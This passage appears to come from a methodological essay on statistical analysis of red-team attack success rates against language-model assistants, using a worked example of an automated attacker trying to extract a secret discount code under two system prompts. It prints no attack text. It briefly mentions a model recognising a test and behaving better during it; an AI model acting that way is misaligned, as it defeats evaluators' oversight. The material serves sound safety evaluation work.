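Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated evaluations with known success rates. They drew 100 true rates between 0 and 1, then generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 observations), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They repeated the whole process five times.

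Normal intervals contained the true rate too rarely, with nominal 95% intervals containing it only 92.5% of the time even with 100 observations. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the observed results with replacement, also contained it too rarely. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it about as often as stated, even in the smallest datasets. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. In comparisons of two independent rates, normal intervals again did badly with few observations, while Bayesian intervals did well.

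The Bayesian methods had an advantage because the researchers drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the methods used as a prior. When they drew the rates from other distributions, Bayesian intervals generally still had coverage at least as good as that of normal intervals. Wilson intervals use no prior and did well in the main test, so the case against normal intervals doesn't depend on accepting Bayesian methods.

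Newer simulations support much of this advice. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested many more methods on synthetic data and samples from real benchmarks. Arawjo also recommends Wilson intervals for single rates and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 observations.

### Large evaluations

For evaluations with many questions, Miller recommends the normal approximation that Bowyer and colleagues criticize. Miller argues that it then works for any score with finite variance, extends easily to paired and clustered data, and makes the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling or the estimate is complicated. Bowyer and colleagues accept the method for benchmarks with thousands of examples but decline to name an exact sample size at which it becomes safe. They argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse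 in large samples.

The accuracy of a normal interval for an attack success rate depends on the number of successes as well as the number of trials. If the true rate is 1%, a 95% normal interval from 400 trials contains it only about 91% of the time. A red team that expects rare successes should therefore use Wilson intervals, even in a fairly large experiment.

### One trial per goal

Fisher's test and Newcombe's interval don't account for testing both prompts on the same goals. Suppose the retailer had instead written 20 goals and run one trial of each under each prompt, again with 9 successes under one prompt and 3 under the other. McNemar's test uses only the goals that the attacker achieved under exactly one prompt. If the prompts are equally strong, each of these goals is as likely to have been achieved under A as under B. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a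 split at least as uneven as the one observed.

The totals of 9 and 3 don't determine the result:

| Achieved under both | Only under A | Only under B | Under neither | Exact p | Mid-p | Bonett–Price interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 5 to 50 points |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2 to 53 points |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.07 | −1 to 56 points |
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0.15 | 0.09 | −4 to 59 points |

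In the first row, every goal achieved under B was also achieved under A, so the evidence that B is safer is fairly strong. In the last row, the attacker achieved three goals only under B, which is harder to explain if B is simply the better defense. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the totals alone, so the team should publish all four counts.

The Bonett–Price interval in the last column adds 1 to each of the "only" counts and 2 to the number of goals, then applies the normal formula for paired data. Arawjo recommends this interval and the mid-p version of McNemar's test for 15 to 100 pairs. In the simulations, the interval's coverage was at least 90% in every setting. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model for paired data. Arawjo found that this model had lower worst-case coverage and more false positives than the Bonett–Price interval, and got worse beyond about 125 pairs.

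*Why Trust Your Agent?* used McNemar's exact test to compare two designs of a healthcare assistant. One type of attack succeeded in 42 of 100 trials against the original design and 25 of 100 against the redesign. The Wilson intervals overlap slightly (32.8% to 51.8% and 17.5% to 34.3%). But 21 attacks worked only against the original and 4 worked only against the redesign, which gives p = 0.0009.

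That test treats the 100 pairs as independent, although they came from only 20 scenarios, each run on five models. The study therefore repeated the comparison with the scenario as the unit. Ten scenarios succeeded against fewer models after the redesign, two succeeded against more, and eight showed no change. A sign test, which measures how likely a split at least this uneven would be by chance, gives p = 0.039. The redesign still looks better, but the evidence is much weaker than the first p-value suggested.

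### Several trials per goal

In the retailer's own experiment, each prompt faced five goals four times. Suppose the results by goal were:

| Goal | Successes under A | Successes under B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50 points |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 50 points |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50 points |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

If the retailer cares only about these five goals, it can compare the prompts within each one. It shuffles the labels A and B among the eight trials on each goal and records the new totals. The shuffles represent what would happen if the prompts were equally strong, and only 2.9% of them produce a gap of six or more successes in either direction. This p-value of 0.03 is lower than Fisher's 0.08 because differences in difficulty between goals no longer add noise.

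To draw a conclusion about new goals, the retailer should treat the five differences as its data. Their mean is 30 points, with a standard deviation of 27.4 and a standard error of 27.4/√5 = 12.2. Because there are only five values, the multiplier should be 2.78, from the t distribution, instead of 1.96. The interval runs from −4 to 64 points (p = 0.07). The retailer would have good evidence that B is safer on the goals it tested, but not that B would be safer on others.

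Five goals are too few for some methods to give any significant result. If B had done better on all five, a two-sided sign test would still give p = 2/32, or 0.06, and more rounds would not lower it.

### Resampling whole goals

With more goals, the team can use a bootstrap that resamples whole goals, keeping all of a goal's trials under both prompts together. This is like the bootstrap for judge errors, but without the correction step. If several goals come from one template, the team should resample templates instead.

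Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used this approach to measure how further training changes a model's behavior. For each of two traits, Kaplan wrote 30 questions with six paraphrases each, or 180 prompts. Answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree, so Kaplan resampled the 30 questions rather than the 180 prompts.

Trials can also cluster in two ways, such as by goal and by context. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, combined 30 attacker goals with 17 user contexts to make 510 cases. They resampled both the goals and the contexts, and kept each case's results under different conditions together. They also checked how much one goal contributed to their results. Leaving it out reduced one effect from 3.2 to 2.0 percentage points. The effect remained clearly different from zero, but its size depended heavily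 on the choice of goals.

Resampling works poorly with few goals. For the five differences in the retailer's table, it gives an interval of 10 to 50 points, while the t distribution gives −4 to 64. Resampling can only reuse the same five goals, so it understates how much a sixth might differ from them.

Miller's clustered standard errors make a similar adjustment with a formula that adds a term for every pair of results in the same cluster. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. This correction also needs many clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on it still contained the true value less often than they should when the dataset was small.

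### Beta-binomial models

A beta-binomial model gives each goal its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution with mean θ and concentration d. The number of successes on a goal follows a binomial distribution with that goal's probability. A large d means the goals are about equally hard, and a small d means they vary widely in difficulty. The correlation between trials on the same goal is 1/(d + 1), so fitting θ and d to the data estimates both the average success rate and the clustering.

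Bowyer and colleagues fitted this model with Bayesian methods, and in their clustered simulations only this approach had the right coverage at every sample size. This is partly because they generated the data from the same model, so coverage could be worse for real goals whose difficulty follows a different pattern.

The model describes one condition at a time. Fitting it separately to A and B would account for clustering but ignore the fact that both prompts were tested on the same goals, so the interval for their difference would usually be too wide. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), which uses mixtures of beta distributions for evaluations on a small budget, has the same problem because its model does not account for questions that are hard for every system.

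### Mixed models

A mixed model can handle shared goals, repeated trials and several attackers together. For binary results, it usually predicts the log odds of success, log[p/(1 − p)]:

log odds = (β₀ + u_goal + w_attacker) + (β₁ + v_goal + x_attacker) × B

Here B is 1 for trials under prompt B and 0 for trials under prompt A. The first bracket describes how likely the attack is to succeed under A, with an overall level β₀, an adjustment u for the goal's difficulty, and an adjustment w for the attacker's skill. The second bracket is the effect of switching to B, with an average β₁ and adjustments v and x that let the effect differ by goal and by attacker. The model treats the adjustments as random draws from distributions whose spread it estimates.

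Many analyses include only the first kind of adjustment, called a random intercept. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which tested models with and without web search, gave each test question a random intercept. This accounts for some questions being harder than others, but assumes search changes the log odds by the same amount on every question. That assumption is risky in red teaming because a prompt may block some goals completely and have no effect on others. Leaving out v would then make the interval for new goals too narrow.

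The model's estimate of the prompt's effect is an odds ratio. From the retailer's raw totals, the odds of success are 9 to 11 under A and 3 to 17 under B, so the odds ratio is about 4.6. Most readers will find a difference in percentage points easier to use. To calculate it, the team can use the model to predict the success rate under each prompt, average the predictions over goals and attackers, and subtract one average from the other.

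A mixed model can estimate how much goals and attackers vary only if the trial includes enough of each. Five goals are barely enough, and two attackers are too few. A team with only two attackers should include each as a fixed category and limit its conclusion to those two.

| Analysis | What the result covers |
|---|---|
| Shuffling labels within each goal | The tested goals and attacker |
| McNemar's test with one trial per goal | Goals like those tested, same attacker |
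| Goal-level differences, or resampling whole goals | Goals like those tested, same attacker |
| Mixed model with goal adjustments only | Goals like those tested, same attackers |
| Mixed model with goal and attacker adjustments | Goals and attackers like those tested |

A claim about goals "like those tested" assumes that the tested goals resemble a random sample of the goals that matter. If the team wrote only easy goals, no statistical model can justify extending the result to hard ones.

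### Official guidance

In February 2026, NIST published the most detailed official advice on mixed models for AI evaluation. It tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and compared mixed models with simpler averages. For accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, mixed models gave estimates close to the averages, with narrower intervals. For accuracy on the benchmark itself, the usual standard error made the intervals too wide because it allowed for random sampling of questions, even though the benchmark's questions are fixed.

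NIST also used the statistical models to separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On one task, some questions were much harder than others, but results on the same question tended to be consistent. The other task's questions varied less in difficulty, but results were less consistent when a question was repeated. A red team that saw the first pattern would have a reason to write more goals, while repeated trials would be more useful under the second.

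The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, only some of which evaluators can check. A team comparing two prompts should expect a smaller gain than NIST found, because 22 models answering the same question provide much more information about its difficulty than two prompts do. According to Arawjo, NIST's researchers warn that no frequentist method is very useful on very small benchmarks.

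None of this guidance addresses attack success rates directly. NIST's publication is about benchmarks, and the July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES excludes both red-team testing and the interpretation of results.

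## Reporting the result, including when no attack succeeds

Suppose the attacker had failed in all 20 trials under prompt B. The observed success rate would be 0%, but the true rate could be well above that. If the true rate were 10%, the attacker would still fail in all 20 independent trials about 12% of the time. The retailer should therefore report the highest success rate that is still plausible after 20 failures.

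### An upper limit after zero successes

If the true success rate is p, the chance that all n independent trials fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no attack succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is 13.9% for 20 trials and 0.57% for the 520 prompts of AdvBench. The top of a two-sided 95% interval is higher (16.8% for 20 trials), so the team should say which it used.

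The rule of three approximates the limit as 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, when p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The rule gives 15% for 20 trials and 0.58% for 520. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it for samples larger than 30.

The exact formula also helps with planning. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, consider a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate under the treatment is below 31%. At 95% confidence, a red team would need these numbers:

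| Success rate to rule out | Trials needed if all of them fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even a prompt with a true attack success rate of 0.5% will probably miss the 1% target in 299 trials. The chance that no attack succeeds is only about 22%, and a single success raises the upper confidence limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The limit of 13.9% assumes that trials are independent and that the judge misses no successes. If the judge recognizes only 66% of real successes, the limit rises to 21%. Clustering can raise the limit more. The retailer's 20 trials cover only five goals, and if each goal either always or never succeeds, repeating a goal adds no information. The limit for new goals would then be 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%.

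Kaur recommends reporting the exact limit from the actual counts, alongside one from a model that allows for clustering. With no successes, however, the team can't estimate how strongly the trials cluster from the data. They would have to take that figure from another condition, such as prompt A.

### Could the attacker have succeeded?

A trial can end with no successful attacks because the attacker was incompetent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a challenge that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. Kaur argues that a trial with no successful attacks is evidence of safety only if the same attack would have been more likely to succeed against a weaker target.

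The likelihood ratio measures this. Let q₁ be the chance that the attack breaks a target too weak to use, and q₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. After n independent attacks that all fail, the ratio is

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

In Kaur's example, an attack breaks 90% of weak targets and 10% of acceptable ones, so it is 1/9 as likely to fail against a weak target as against an acceptable one (0.1/0.9). If the team initially thought the target was equally likely to be weak or acceptable, one failed attack should lower its estimate of the chance that the target is weak from 50% to 10%. But if the attack breaks 90% of both kinds, the ratio is 1 and a failure doesn't help the team tell which kind it tested. A failure is also uninformative if the attack almost never breaks either kind.

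Kaur's formula also shows when a fixed list of prompts is useful. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 independent prompts, the result favors a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but favors 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

To estimate q₁, the team needs a positive control, a condition it already knows is breakable. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a target the team knows is acceptable.

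Prompt A can serve as the retailer's positive control. If the attacker succeeded in 9 of 20 trials under A and none of 20 under B, the successes under A would show that the attacker can break the assistant, and the difference between the prompts would be significant (p = 0.001 on Fisher's test). The team should also check the results for each goal. If the attacker never achieved two of the goals under either prompt, its failure to achieve them under B is weak evidence that B protects against them.

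A team without such a prompt can write one, for example by omitting the instruction to keep the discount code secret. It should run this control prompt in the same rounds, with the same attacker, goals, turn limit and judge. If the model reveals the code immediately under the control prompt, the team learns only that the test setup works. A better control is just weak enough that the retailer would reject it.

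Even a successful control has limits. Kaplan trained a model on harmful medical advice to see whether a set of test questions would detect the change. They did detect it, as the model's share of acceptable answers about self-interest was 12 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on correct advice. When only 75% of the training answers were harmful, the difference was about 1 point, which could easily have been chance. But Kaplan had let the model reason before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points lower. The retailer should therefore test the control and the new prompt with the settings its customers will use, and limit its conclusions to those settings. The check could also miss bad behavior if the model recognizes the test and behaves better during it.

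### When both prompts look equally safe

If the attacker fails in all 20 trials of each prompt, the observed difference is zero, but Newcombe's 95% interval for the true difference runs from −16 to 16 percentage points. The result therefore doesn't show that the prompts are equally safe. The team also can't report a ratio of the two success rates, because that would require dividing by zero. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios*, a medical statistics paper, notes that recommendations for this situation include reporting only the absolute difference.

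To claim that two prompts, A and B, are about equally safe, the team needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference it is willing to ignore. It must choose the margin before the experiment, since afterward it could pick one just wide enough to fit the data. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) recommends two one-sided tests. One tests whether A's attack success rate could exceed B's by the margin or more, and the other tests the reverse. If the team rejects both possibilities at the 5% level, it can claim equivalence within the margin. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to fit inside the margin.

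If the prompts have the same true success rate p and the trials are independent, 80% power takes roughly

n per condition = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin².

At a true rate of 15%, that is 219 trials per prompt for a margin of 10 points and 874 for a margin of 5. For two systems tested on the same questions, Singh replaces 2p(1 − p) with the share of questions on which their results differ. Singh also uses 0.84 instead of 1.282, which gives only 60% power when the true difference is zero, because both tests have to succeed.

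Singh's main example shows that a small measured difference doesn't establish equivalence. Two compressed versions of a language model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics questions, but on 17.7% of the questions only one version was right. By Singh's formula, showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 questions, but actually reaching 80% power would take about 3,780.

When the attacker never succeeds under either prompt, neither true success rate is likely to exceed the upper limit, so the difference between them is unlikely to exceed it either. With 20 failed attacks under each prompt, the team can claim equivalence only if its margin was at least 14 percentage points. The margin could be as small as 5 points with 59 failures under each prompt, or 1 point with 299.

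A margin of 1 percentage point can still be too wide. Success rates of 0.9% and 0.1% differ by less than that, but an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 60% chance of at least one success against the first prompt and a 10% chance against the second. If the retailer expects persistent attackers, it should apply the margin to the chance of at least one success over the number of attempts they are likely to make.

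A positive control is especially important here, because a useless attacker makes any two prompts look equivalent. Drug trials have the same problem. In a notice about clinical trial guidance, the FDA (the US drug regulator) defines "assay sensitivity" as whether a trial could have detected a difference between treatments if there was one, and calls it particularly important in equivalence trials.

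### How published studies report their results

Few studies report the statistics readers need to compare attack success rates. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 papers from 2022 to 2025 that used these rates to evaluate attacks on language models. Only four included any statistical analysis, and two of those used it for purposes other than evaluating attacks, such as measuring agreement between human labelers. The other two, 5% of the papers, reported precision and recall, which measure classification accuracy and don't show whether chance could explain a difference in success rates. If the 40 papers were a random sample of the field, the 5% figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 17% for the field as a whole.

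Kaur reviewed nine documents from AI developers, including technical reports and system cards for GPT-4, Gemini, Llama and Claude models. Only one result across them included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests. None of the documents gave the information about clustering needed to interpret such a result. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and its newest document dates from May 2025, so it doesn't cover models released in 2026.

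Other kinds of AI testing have similar gaps. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that only 16.0% of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed used any statistical test. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original. None had a margin stated in advance, and five came with too little information for a reader to check the numbers. Singh did not conclude that any of the claims was false.

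These omissions can change conclusions. Beyer and colleagues note that widely used sets of harmful prompts usually contain only 100 to 500, and that some studies use as few as 40. They calculate that key results in one prominent safety paper would have been inconclusive with only public test sets.

### What to report

A red team comparing prompts should publish the following:

- The number of successes and trials under each prompt. A rate of 15% could mean 3 of 20, which leaves a range of 5% to 36%, or 300 of 2,000, which leaves 13% to 17%.
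- The unit of analysis. Readers need to know whether a percentage counts replies, trials, or goals achieved at least once.
- The number of goals, the number of trials on each, and the results for each goal under each prompt. Readers can then make paired comparisons and see whether one goal accounts for most of the difference.
- The number of rounds, the order of the prompts, and what the team reset between trials. An attacker's notes or the assistant's memory could otherwise link trials that look independent.
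- The turn limit and the number of successes at each turn. If attacks were still succeeding at the last turn, a longer limit would probably have produced more successes.
- The number of attempts allowed, including retries and restarts. More attempts raise the success rate, so Nguyen and colleagues also recommend testing the plain request with the same number.
- The stopping rule, how often the team checked the results, and how many prompts it compared. Extra looks and extra comparisons both raise the risk of a false positive.
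- The definition of success, who or what judged it, and the judge's estimated error rates under each prompt. A judge that misses more successes under B makes B look safer than it is.
- The smallest difference the team planned to detect, the power to detect it, and whether the test was one-sided, so that readers can interpret a null result.
- The interval for the difference, the method behind it, and whether it covers only the tested goals or new ones too. Separate intervals for A and B don't answer the retailer's question.

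The team should also publish the results of any positive control and the exact settings of the attacker and target. In one test by Beyer and colleagues, the same attack on the same model had a success rate between 71% and 85%, depending on technical details such as how the software formatted the conversation. Without a system message, the rate was 47%.

Nguyen and colleagues add that collecting many responses within one run is not a substitute for repeating the whole experiment. Each of the retailer's rounds repeats every goal under both prompts, so the team should publish each round's results as well as the totals.

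Kaur's template for reporting a clean result has 22 entries, including the likelihood ratio and the strongest claim that the result supports. A laboratory that has never run its attack against a positive control lacks some of the data needed to complete the template, although Kaur says that laboratories already have all of it.

### A model results paragraph

The paragraph below reports the retailer's original experiment, using the invented results for each goal from the earlier analysis. It assumes that the team fixed the number of rounds and chose its test in advance, and that people judged every transcript.

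> An automated attacker pursued five goals against the customer-service assistant, with four trials per goal under each prompt. It succeeded in 9 of 20 trials under prompt A (45%) and 3 of 20 under prompt B (15%). The difference was 30 percentage points (95% Newcombe interval 2 to 53), but was not significant on the planned test (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p = 0.08). These calculations treat the trials as independent. All the successes came on three of the five goals, and an analysis that treats the goals as a sample gives an interval of −4 to 64 points. The team ran four rounds, as planned, with the prompts in random order and nothing carried over between trials. Each trial was a single attempt that ended at the first success or after three turns. Under A, 4 successes came at turn one, 3 at turn two and 2 at turn three. Under B, one came at each turn. Two people who did not know which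 prompt was in use read every transcript and agreed on all 40 results. The team did not calculate power in advance. An experiment of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 45% to 5%, but only a 44% chance of detecting a fall from 45% to 15%. The results suggest that prompt B may resist this attacker better in short conversations, but a larger experiment is needed to confirm this. They do not show how either prompt would perform against other attackers or in longer conversations.

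Reporting only that prompt B "cut successful attacks by two thirds" would be misleading. That describes the 40 trials correctly, but an approximate 95% interval for the true change runs from an 89% fall to a 5% rise. Reporting only "no significant difference" would be just as misleading, since the true difference could be as large as 53 percentage points.
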